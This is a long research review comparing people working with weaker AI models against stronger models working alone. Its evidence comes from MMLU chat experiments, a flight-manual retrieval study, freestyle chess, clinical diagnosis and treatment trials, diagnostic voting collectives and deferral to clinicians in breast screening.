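AI agents did nearly all the work of this second analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers. Humans checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI model from another developer agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the sample of extracted data it checked. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the models in it are presumably well behind the frontier systems of late 2026.

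Both analyses give some support to dividing the work. In the first, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far too uncertain to mean much. In the second, teams with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger partner (p = 0.031), but this comparison was exploratory, one of many the researchers ran without correcting for multiple tests.

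Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 74 papers behind the 2024 paper and argue in their reply, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

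Results with feedback averaged 0.12 above the better partner, and those without it averaged 0.17 below. The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers:

| AI explained its answers | Results | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

An explanation may well make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never learns it was wrong. But none of the experiments varied only the feedback, and Berger and colleagues call for studies that do.

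If feedback has this effect, it slightly favours weaker models that stay in use for a long time. Staff can learn where a local model fails if they use it for two years and someone tells them how their cases turned out. They have to keep relearning this if they get a new frontier system every few months.

### All five arms in one experiment

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran every arm the hospital in the first section would want, but with school and college questions instead of patients. They recruited 650 online workers in the United States and used 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which developers commonly report their models' scores. Participants chatted with either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, without knowing which. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

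Half the participants had to answer on their own before using the chatbot, and the other half could use it immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for those who answered on their own first. The figures for people alone come from participants assigned to Llama.

| Subject | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
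| Elementary maths | 81 | 88 | 90 | 99 | 90 |
| High-school maths | 45 | 64 | 64 | 85 | 73 |
| College maths | 40 | 41 | 48 | 73 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 46 | 62 | 73 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 79 | 49 | 74 | 72 | 78 |

People with Llama fell 9 to 25 points short of GPT-4o alone in maths and physics (fourth and fifth columns). In physics, the team scored 11 points above Llama alone and 27 above people alone, but this synergy wasn't enough to close the 35-point capability gap between the two models.

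On moral scenarios, people with Llama scored 2 points more than GPT-4o alone. Net correction (25 points) exceeded the capability gap (23 points), so the condition held, though a 2-point lead is well within the margin of error. Llama probably didn't help, since people alone scored 79%, at least as high as they did with it. (In the group assigned to GPT-4o, people alone scored 73%.) These participants resemble Doctor C in the first section.

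The result also depends on how the stronger model answers. In the table, GPT-4o could write out its reasoning as it would for an ordinary user. Many published scores come from tests that require a single-letter answer. Tested that way, with a few worked examples, GPT-4o scored 74% on elementary maths and 49% on high-school maths. People with Llama would have beaten it by about 15 points in both, but only because the stronger model's answers were restricted. Any claim that a team beat a frontier system therefore needs a check on how that system was allowed to answer.

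Chang and colleagues had access to a stronger model than GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which they used to help find faulty questions. A comparison with o1 would presumably have been harder for the teams.

### What people lose when they get only the weaker model

Restricting access to the stronger model seems to lower scores much less when people work with the models than when the models work alone. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by about 25 points. People with GPT-4o beat people with Llama by only 5 points if they first answered on their own, and by 9 if they went straight to the chatbot.

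The gap shrank only partly because people made up for the weaker model. In the table, people added about 9 points to Llama's average score, mostly from moral scenarios, and took about 10 points off GPT-4o's. So roughly half of the narrowing happened because people got less out of the stronger model than it could do by itself.

Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always got right alone but a participant got wrong. GPT-4o had given the participant the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Usually the participant had asked something different from the original question, often leaving out information needed to solve it. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice from a machine, therefore explains only a minority of these failures, because in most of them GPT-4o never gave the right answer.

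Part of this comes from the study's design. The researchers wanted to imitate someone with a question in mind, so the website blocked participants from copying the question into the chat. An office worker with a document on screen would paste it. The 10-point loss with GPT-4o is therefore probably larger than that worker's would be, and the measured gap between people with strong and weak models is probably too small.

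Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. Their data cover 667 people and the same two models as ChatBench, so this looks like a reanalysis of that data rather than a second experiment. By "synergy" they mean an improvement over people alone, which this report calls augmentation.

Riedl and Weidmann also find that people who were better at working out what others know and think got better results with the AI, but not on their own. Skill at working with AI, they find, is partly separate from skill at solving the problems. If that is right, choosing or training the right users could matter about as much as a modest difference between models. Good users could overcome a 6-point difference in benefit fairly easily, but a 25-point gap against a model working alone would be much harder to close.

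### Three model sizes and a flight manual

People did better relative to their own models in an experiment that let them look things up. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual. Each person had the manual and a chatbot built on one of three open-weight Llama models, with 3 billion, 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. For each query, software found the five most relevant passages and passed them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

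The researchers also gave each model the original questions once, with the same retrieval software but no person. At all three sizes, people with the model scored significantly higher than the model did in that single attempt. People with the 8B model did better than people with the 3B model, but the 8B and 70B groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.354).

This is encouraging for an organisation choosing which model to run on its own hardware. If people with the 8B model did about as well as people with the 70B model, who clearly beat the 70B model's single attempt, the 8B group may well have beaten it too. However, Froma and colleagues tested each group only against its own model. With fewer than 40 people in each group and nine questions, they could have missed a moderate advantage for the 70B group.

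The bigger problem is how little the models were allowed to do alone. Most participants began by pasting in the question, which is nearly what the researchers did to get the model-only score. When that failed, participants split the question up, reworded it, or found a useful passage in the manual and gave it to the chatbot. The model working alone couldn't try or search again.

An AI agent can do all of those things without a person. Froma and colleagues propose testing whether several small models could imitate this back-and-forth. The experiment shows that several attempts with access to the manual beat one attempt without it, but until someone runs that test, it is unclear how much of the gain required human judgement. The study also had no group that used only the manual, so it can't measure augmentation.

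On one question, participants often failed to catch the chatbot's mistake. The question asked how long a plane takes to turn around in the air at the standard rate, which requires a 180-degree turn. The chatbot often gave the time for a full 360-degree turn, and participants often copied that figure even when the text in front of them said 360.

Participants rated the 3B model about as highly as the other two on most questions, although people who used it got fewer answers right. An organisation that chose a model by asking staff which they preferred could easily choose one that was too weak.

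### When the model decides whom to ask

A weaker model may also be worse at detecting when it needs help. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model and a person play a small maze game together. Each had a piece, and the pair won when either piece reached the target. On every turn, the model chose whether to move its own piece or hand the turn to the person, usually with a suggested direction.

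Three of the four models could solve almost any of these mazes alone. When the person's piece was closer to the target, these models gave the person the first turn about 80% of the time. Otherwise, they almost always moved their own piece. The fourth model, Cohere's Command R, solved only 22% of the mazes alone, and its decisions to involve the person had little to do with whose piece was closer.

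All four human players co-wrote the paper, and the person's advantage came from a shorter path rather than better judgement. Still, the result is a reason for caution about deferral systems that rely on a weak model to select the cases a person should see.

### When a better tool makes people careless

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy on the same task, which none of the clinical studies in the previous section did. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, recruiters with the better AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those with the deliberately flawed one.

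Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people put in less effort when the AI is better, because checking a recommendation helps only if it is wrong. A recruiter who checks ten applications will usually find an error if the tool is wrong on one in four, but if it is wrong on one in twenty, most checks find nothing and people stop checking. The recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on each application and accepted fewer recommendations automatically. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

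This is the best evidence that a weaker model can produce a better team. But it compares two kinds of team, so it doesn't settle whether recruiters with the weaker AI would beat the better AI alone. If the careless recruiters had accepted every recommendation, their score would have been the better AI's own score, and the group with the weaker AI would have beaten it. But if they also overruled good recommendations, the better AI might have outscored both groups.

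The effect doesn't appear in the experiments with language models. In ChatBench, people with GPT-4o did at least as well as people with Llama in every subject. In the flight-manual study, people with the 70B model did better than people with the 3B model. Neither study used experts doing their normal job, who have the most to contribute and so the most to lose by not paying attention. Together, the two kinds of result suggest to me that carelessness can cancel out a modest improvement in the tool, but seldom a large one.

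A stronger model can also fail to pass on what it knows. Quan Shi, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues tested this in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025), an experiment with 118 people. Participants discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then had to solve it alone. Models with higher benchmark scores generally led to better results, but there were clear exceptions. The experiment measures what a person takes away from the conversation, whereas in most jobs the model would still be there to help. The findings matter more for oversight than for those jobs, since a reviewer who hasn't understood a model's reasoning will struggle to find mistakes in it.

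### Freestyle chess

The record in chess covers decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997. In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, where entrants could consult other people and any computer. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, against a field that included grandmasters who also used chess programs.

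Kasparov made the tournament famous in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong computer alone, and even better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He also wrote that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. People quote the Hydra claim less often, but only it describes a direct comparison.

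The amateurs' victory is well documented. Kasparov attributed it to their process, but this is his interpretation of a single event. A tournament win depends on a small number of games, and the same computers didn't also play without the two amateurs, so there is no way to measure what the pair added.

The record shows that people can still improve on a machine that plays better than they do. In June 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the best players in the world, by 5½ points to ½. If Kasparov is right about Hydra and the laptop, a person's knowledge of where chess programs went wrong still mattered more than the difference in strength between the machines. This would be an exception to the average result in the meta-analyses.

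The advantage didn't last, though it is hard to say when it ended. In November 2013, the economist Tyler Cowen, who had written admiringly about freestyle teams, pointed to players who suspected that the human no longer added anything. A year later, Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that mixed teams had won 53 games and programs alone 42 in the 2014 Freestyle Battle. Those totals depend on how many of each entered and what hardware they had, so they don't establish whether the human still helped. In correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so a human player has very little room to improve on the program.

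## Clinical trials of doctors with language models

Doctors are having much the same argument that freestyle chess players had in 2013. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied that doctors have to be involved for now, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

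Three randomised trials used written cases to test doctors with a language model, doctors without one, and the model alone, so they can at least show whether doctors using the model do as well as the model alone. All three used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Giving doctors an ordinary chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, each based on a real patient. All could use their normal reference tools, such as Google and the clinical reference UpToDate. A random half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

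The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a moderate one.

The 92% comes from only 18 answers, because the researchers ran GPT-4 three times on each of the six cases. The confidence interval for its lead over the doctors without AI is 2 to 30 points, so GPT-4 very likely did better than they did, but the size of its lead is quite uncertain.

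The doctors with GPT-4 would have scored about 16 points higher if they had submitted the model's answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain the gap, since they had refined their own prompt in advance and most of the doctors had little practice. A later analysis of doctors' chat logs gives this explanation little support. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026) report in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* that some doctors entered the whole case, while others copied parts of it, wrote a summary or typed short searches. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Some doctors may therefore have seen good answers and not used them. The experiments on machine advice in a later section test this possibility more directly.

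### Decisions about treatment

The same group ran a second trial on deciding what to do for a patient, where there is often no single right answer. For example, the best plan for a lung nodule found by accident on a scan depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for follow-up. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reports the results for 92 doctors and five cases. The doctors received each case in stages and couldn't revise earlier answers.

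Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points. They also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, close to the doctors who used it. The confidence interval for that difference runs from 9 points higher for GPT-4 alone to 7 points higher for doctors using it, so the trial can't rule out that the doctors did modestly better or worse than the model alone.

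Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the trial's preprint, that the marking scheme gave points for every answer an expert panel considered reasonable. Nobody could be expected to list them all, so the low scores don't mean that the doctors failed. The scheme didn't deduct points for wrong answers, which gave longer answers an advantage, and GPT-4 writes long answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain from GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 3.7.

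This marking scheme could miss harm, so the researchers also rated how likely each response was to hurt a patient. They put 4.2% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 in the highest category, compared with 2.9% for the other doctors. The middle category held 8.5% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 and 11.4% from the others. These ratings don't clearly show that GPT-4 made the doctors' plans more or less dangerous.

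It is unclear why doctors got almost all of GPT-4's advantage in this trial and almost none in the first. The advantage was smaller here, at 8 points instead of 18, and the doctors spent longer on each case. Barone and colleagues list differences in the task, the available information, the scoring and the interaction as possible reasons. Chance could also explain some of the contrast, since the two trials used only 11 cases in total.

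### Making the model and the doctor compare answers

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix the problem by changing how doctors used the model. They reused the first trial's cases and marking scheme with 70 new doctors, in December 2024 and January 2025. A long standing instruction turned GPT-4 into a tool that worked in steps:

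1. The model analysed the case and gave five possible diagnoses and seven next steps.
2. It compared its analysis with the doctor's, showed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.
3. The doctor could then question it before submitting a final answer.

A member of the research team first showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the model. This removed one way of losing information, a problem that had greatly hurt the results of GPT-4o users in ChatBench. One group saw the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked alone with the usual resources, then pasted in the case together with their answers.

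Doctors averaged 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second. The second group averaged 75% before seeing the model's answers, and this is the figure used for doctors without AI. Those doctors knew that help was coming and might have tried less hard at first, but their score is close to the 74% that a separate control group averaged in the earlier trial.

The trial's preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), gives the model's score when working alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. The journal version repeats both figures and mentions a median of 89.5% in its discussion. Most likely, 90% is the rounded median and 87% is the average. The doctors' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer figure to compare them with.

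| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone | Team minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary chatbot | 74 | 76 | 92 | −16 |
| Treatment, ordinary chatbot | 36 | 43 | 44 | −1 |
| Diagnosis, model second | 75 | 82 | 87 | −5 |
| Diagnosis, model first | 75 | 85 | 87 | −2 |

(The first row gives medians and the others averages.)

Like Doctor B in the first section, the doctors with GPT-4 in every row did better than doctors without it, though only slightly in the first row, but no better than the model alone. The last column corresponds to net correction, although these scores give partial credit. Except in the first row, the differences are small enough to be noise. Doctors in the model-first group could have scored 87% by copying the model, so their 85% doesn't show that they contributed anything.

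Everett and colleagues credit the workflow for the improvement on the earlier trial. That is plausible, but they had no group using an ordinary chatbot for comparison. Their doctors also had more experience with AI. About 8% had never used it, compared with 20% of the earlier trial's GPT-4 group.

The order mattered because the model apparently repeated the doctor's answers when it saw them first, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of cases where the model went first, its list included all three of the doctor's own diagnoses only 3% of the time. When it had the doctor's answers, this rose to 48%. Its agreement was therefore weaker evidence that the doctor was right than it seemed. A simple remedy would be to run the model on the case alone and show it the doctor's answers only afterwards.

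The model's second opinion raised the score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

### During a consultation

Written cases give the doctor all the facts at once. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and its smaller version, with access to over 1,000 clinical guidelines. One of the paper's authors works for Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

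With the assistant, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The gain for the first-choice diagnosis was 9 percentage points and could have been due to chance. The comparison overstates the assistant's benefit because the doctors without it couldn't look anything up, while in a real clinic they could at least have searched for the symptoms.

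An exploratory comparison found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the assistant alone. In the 140 assisted consultations, the assistant marked the correct diagnosis as highly likely 89 times, and the doctors' first choice was correct 79 times. However, the assistant could apparently mark more than one diagnosis as highly likely, which would make its task easier.

The assistant received only the answers to questions that a doctor had chosen to ask, so it wasn't really working alone. If it had conducted the interview itself, it might have missed facts that the doctors brought out, or found some that they missed.

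The benefit was largest in the hardest quarter of cases, at 44 points, while in the easiest quarter doctors did 8 points worse with the assistant. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers classed a case as hard when the unassisted doctors in the same experiment got it wrong. A case on which those doctors were just unlucky would also seem to show a large benefit. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis.

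### Where doctors improved on the model

Doctors did add something in a study of writing, not clinical decisions. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* (Kokita, Haruna and colleagues, 2026) used three invented cases of patients close to death in intensive care, each with five questions from the patient or family. Some intensive-care doctors wrote answers without AI, while others revised drafts by OpenAI's GPT-5. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare then rated these answers and GPT-5's unedited ones on a five-point scale, without knowing which was which.

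| Median rating | Doctor alone | GPT-5 alone | Doctor revising GPT-5's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical validity, rated by doctors and nurses | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Empathy, rated by doctors and nurses | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Empathy, rated by others | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

This is synergy on all three measures. It fits the pattern in the meta-analyses, since the doctors were about as good as the model and the task was to create content. According to the study's statistical models, a stronger model would have to be rated about 0.6 points higher than GPT-5 for validity and 0.9 points higher for empathy to match the revised answers.

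The result is less certain than those gaps suggest. Raters agreed very little about validity, and none of them was an intensive-care specialist. GPT-5 had only one attempt at each answer. The study also had no group in which one doctor revised another doctor's draft, so having a second reader might explain the gain as well as anything specific to AI. Still, of the studies in this section, this one gives the best reason to think that a doctor with a weaker model could beat a stronger model alone, at least when writing to a frightened family.

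### Pooled estimates

Across studies, doctors get a small benefit from language models. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 doctors and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations over doctors without a model (95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). In the treatment trial, that would be about 3 points. The analysis of generative AI in the previous section found an average gain over people alone of 0.53, more than twice as large. Doctors may gain less because they already know the subject and, in many trials, have good reference tools.

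Barone and colleagues report a study of AMIE, Google's medical system, in which 20 clinicians worked on 302 published cases. The clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top ten 51.7% of the time with AMIE and 44.4% of the time with ordinary search tools. Unlike the gain in the Spanish consultations, this 7-point gain is over doctors who could look things up.

The pooled 0.20 estimates augmentation, the gain doctors get from using a model, so it can't show whether doctors with a model did as well as the model alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also examined that question in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. They found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. In studies with all three arms (doctors alone, the model alone, and doctors with the model), doctors with the model did not always beat the model alone.

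The review had little evidence to pool. For diagnostic accuracy, it could combine only two studies, and the interval ran from a twelvefold reduction to a 33-fold improvement. Two studies with combined scores for diagnosis and treatment gave an average gain of 4.9 points, but the predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

Sánchez (2026) is more pessimistic about diagnosis. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, he concludes that AI helps doctors with well-defined detection tasks, such as finding cancers on mammograms, but not with open-ended reasoning. His only evidence for the claim about open-ended reasoning is the first Goh trial, and Everett and colleagues got a different result on the same cases.

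### Stronger systems working alone

Researchers have also tested much stronger systems without a doctor. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is software that has a language model play a panel of doctors, who propose diagnoses and choose the next test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes a test of it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors and AI systems start with a short summary and must request each further finding from a second model, which has access to the full record.

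In June 2025, King and Nori (2025) announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO had diagnosed up to 85% of the cases correctly, over four times the rate of experienced doctors. The doctors scored 20%, according to *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs* (McKay), but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI. A generalist with such a patient would normally look things up, ask someone or refer the patient to a specialist, so the 20% score is a poor guide to how doctors perform in practice.

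By October 2026, the reported advantage had roughly halved. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. If the system's accuracy was still about 85%, a ratio just above two would put the doctors at around 40%. Changing which doctors are tested, or what they may consult, can affect the reported advantage as much as improving the AI. Neither claim covers doctors working with a weaker model.

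A Harvard-led study by Brodeur and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) is more useful here because it reused the cases from both Goh trials. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from September 2024, scored 97% on the diagnostic cases and 89% on the treatment cases. The study compares these scores with medians of 74% and 34% for doctors in the Goh trials' control groups, who could use Google and UpToDate but no language model.

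Brodeur and colleagues also tested the model on the records of 76 real emergency patients. With the information available at triage, when staff first assess a patient, it gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a doctor giving a second opinion, a difference of nine patients.

### A doctor with GPT-4 against a later system

Because the cases are the same, doctors using GPT-4 can be compared with o1-preview, a later model, working alone. On diagnosis, the doctors scored 76% and o1-preview scored 97%. On treatment, the doctors' median was 41% and o1-preview scored 89%. Even with the best workflow in the Everett trial, doctors scored 85% on the diagnostic cases, about 12 points below o1-preview.

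The two shortfalls have different causes. On diagnosis, only 5 points of the shortfall come from the capability gap between GPT-4 and o1-preview. The other 16 arise because doctors using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, and a better workflow could recover most of those. On treatment, doctors using GPT-4 scored almost as well as GPT-4 alone, but o1-preview scored about 45 points higher than GPT-4. Bringing doctors up to GPT-4's level would therefore barely raise their treatment scores.

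The systems of late 2026 are stronger still, and they would very probably also beat a doctor with GPT-4 on these cases, because the estimates of net correction in these trials were zero at best. Given random error, the true values could be slightly positive, particularly in the treatment trial, but not as high as 45 points.

Nobody has run this comparison as a trial, though. The doctors with GPT-4 took part in 2023 and 2024, and graders scored o1-preview's answers separately. Graders who know or guess that they are marking a new model may be more generous. This is somewhat less of a concern for the diagnostic cases, because doctors without AI scored almost the same in the Everett trial as in the Goh trial, even though the graders were different.

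The jump from 44% to 89% on treatment may also overstate the improvement. The marking scheme rewards complete lists and doesn't penalise errors, so a model that writes more thorough answers can gain many points without choosing better treatment. Adjusting for length removed over 40% of the doctors' gain from GPT-4 and might shrink this gain too.

GPT-4 is also far behind the open-weight models that hospitals can now run themselves. A doctor using one of those models would probably start from better answers, and the model would be closer in capability to a frontier system. None of these trials tested doctors with such a model.

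### What a written case leaves out

In all the trials on written cases, the "model alone" relied on doctors who had already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which findings to write down. Goh and colleagues replaced phrases that would give away the diagnosis, changing *livedo reticularis*, for example, to a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the cases harder to diagnose, but a doctor still had to notice the rash first. The researchers warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a doctor.

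AI systems can also compete with doctors when somebody has to ask the questions. In the Polish consultations in the first section, the AI systems interviewed the patients, and Gemini named the right diagnosis first more often than the doctors did. Barone and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which AMIE handled 100 simulated cases over several visits, and specialists judged its treatment decisions no worse than those of 21 family doctors. But simulated patients answer when asked, and a system that works through text can't press on an abdomen, so in a hospital someone would have to do that and report what they felt. If that person has to judge which findings matter, the system is no longer autonomous in this report's sense.

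Doctors might therefore do better against the model when they see real patients, because they can notice things that never reach the record. The closest evidence comes from the emergency cases, where the model led by 12 points. That lead was smaller than on the written cases, but the scoring was also different. The doctors in that test still read records instead of meeting patients, so they could not observe anything the records left out.

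The marking scheme in the first Goh trial and the Everett trial gave only 4 of its 19 points for the final diagnosis and next steps, and the other 15 for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against each. Language models are very good at writing such lists, while a busy doctor may reach the right diagnosis but leave half of the answers blank. In the Everett trial, a second opinion from the model raised doctors' total score by 7 percentage points, but their score on the final diagnosis and next steps by 15. The total score therefore understated how much the model helped doctors with the decisions that would affect a patient. It may also misstate how far they trailed the model on those decisions.

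In a LinkedIn post, the physician Sumant Ranji urges caution about Emanuel and Khosla's prediction because of what medicine has learned from decades of trying to improve the quality of care. Researchers distinguish between how clinicians carry out care and what happens to patients, and good scores for care don't guarantee good results for patients. All the studies in this section measured answers, explanations or simulated consultations. A later section covers the evidence on patients, which comes from tools that hospitals and clinics already use.

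## Studies that combine human and machine judgements by rule

In the first Goh trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points below GPT-4 alone. That result doesn't show whether the doctors had little to add or made poor use of what they had. Some studies can separate these explanations by taking the final decision away from people. The person and the model answer the same question separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers. The rule may average the answers, count them as votes, or determine which partner decides.

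In these studies, people answer without seeing the model's answer, and a rule combines the two. A doctor therefore can't abandon a correct diagnosis because of a fluent explanation, or ignore good advice from the model. The result depends on how much the person's errors differ from the model's and how well the rule uses that difference. Researchers can also apply such rules to old records, which lets them test many combinations on thousands of cases with little extra work.

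### Doctors and models voting on a diagnosis

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models each listed five diagnoses for every case. Software matched all the answers to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis.

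The rule gives each diagnosis $d$ a score:

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}$$

Here $r_j(d)$ is the rank of diagnosis $d$ on member $j$'s list, and $w_j$ is that member's weight. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and then pulmonary embolism, while a model lists pulmonary embolism and then asthma. If both weights are 1, pulmonary embolism scores 1.5, pneumonia 1 and asthma 0.5, so the group's first choice is the doctor's second.

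The researchers set the weights on a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. A member's weight rises with each case it gets right, and rises more if the rest of the group got it wrong. Most doctors had answered too few cases to be weighted individually, so all doctors share one weight.

One doctor combined with any of the five models did better than either alone. Adding a doctor helped the worst model most and the best model least. Adding either of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Even Meta's Llama 2, which was less accurate than the average doctor, generally helped a little.

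The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, listed the right diagnosis in 65.0% of cases, according to the study's preprint, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (2024). Whether a doctor with a weaker model could beat that depends on how often the doctor lists the diagnoses that model misses. When a model left out the right diagnosis, an individual doctor listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. These rates limit what the doctor can add, because a combined list can't contain a diagnosis that neither member named. The last column below shows the result of applying both ends of the range to each model's misses.

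| Weaker model | Right diagnosis among its five | Points behind Claude 3 Opus | Most that one doctor could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.7% | 2.3 | 11 to 14 |
| Mistral Large | 57.1% | 7.9 | 13 to 16 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 55.4% | 9.6 | 13 to 17 |
| Llama 2 70B | 44.8% | 20.2 | 17 to 21 |

A doctor with GPT-4 probably beat Claude, since the pair needed only a small part of the possible gain to do so. A doctor with Llama 2 would have needed practically all of it and almost certainly fell short.

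The combined list of five doctors contained the right diagnosis in 78% of cases, well above Claude's score and also above the 71.8% for all five models combined. Adding even Llama 2, the weakest model, generally helped, so five doctors with Llama 2 very probably beat the strongest model alone. Most of that advantage came from the doctors, who outscored the strongest model without any model's help.

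Adding a second model can bring some of the same benefit as adding a doctor. GPT-4 and Mistral Large, both weaker than Claude, together reached 66.3% and beat it with no human involved. But models tend to share errors. They agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong, and adding doctors improved even the group of five models.

The models might have done better if the researchers hadn't told them to list diagnoses without any explanation, which stopped them from reasoning in writing. In ChatBench, a similar restriction lowered GPT-4o's score on elementary maths by 25 points. The cases are also unusual, because editors chose them partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper limit on what clinics could expect.

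The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes these collectives as especially promising for regions with few doctors. The finding that medical students combined with models could outperform individual doctors is more relevant to these regions, because they can hardly ask five doctors about each patient.

### Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

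Voting needs a human answer for every case. Deferral asks for one only when the model seems likely to be wrong. Google's CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested on breast X-rays and chest X-rays, works like this:

1. An existing AI system reads an image and gives it a score between 0 (certainly no disease) and 1 (certainly disease).
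2. For a set of past cases, CoDoC compares these scores with the clinicians' readings and the true results. It estimates at which scores clinicians were more reliable than the AI system.
3. These scores form a band, usually somewhere in the middle.
4. When a new image scores inside the band, a clinician reads it without help from the AI. Outside the band, the AI system's answer is final.

CoDoC doesn't use the images or change the AI system, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product. A few hundred past cases are typically enough to set it up, according to *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023).

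The British breast screening data covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two readers normally assess each woman's images, and sometimes a third gives an opinion.

| | Cancers found | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
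| AI, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| AI, deferring to the full two-reader process | 68.3% | 96.9% |

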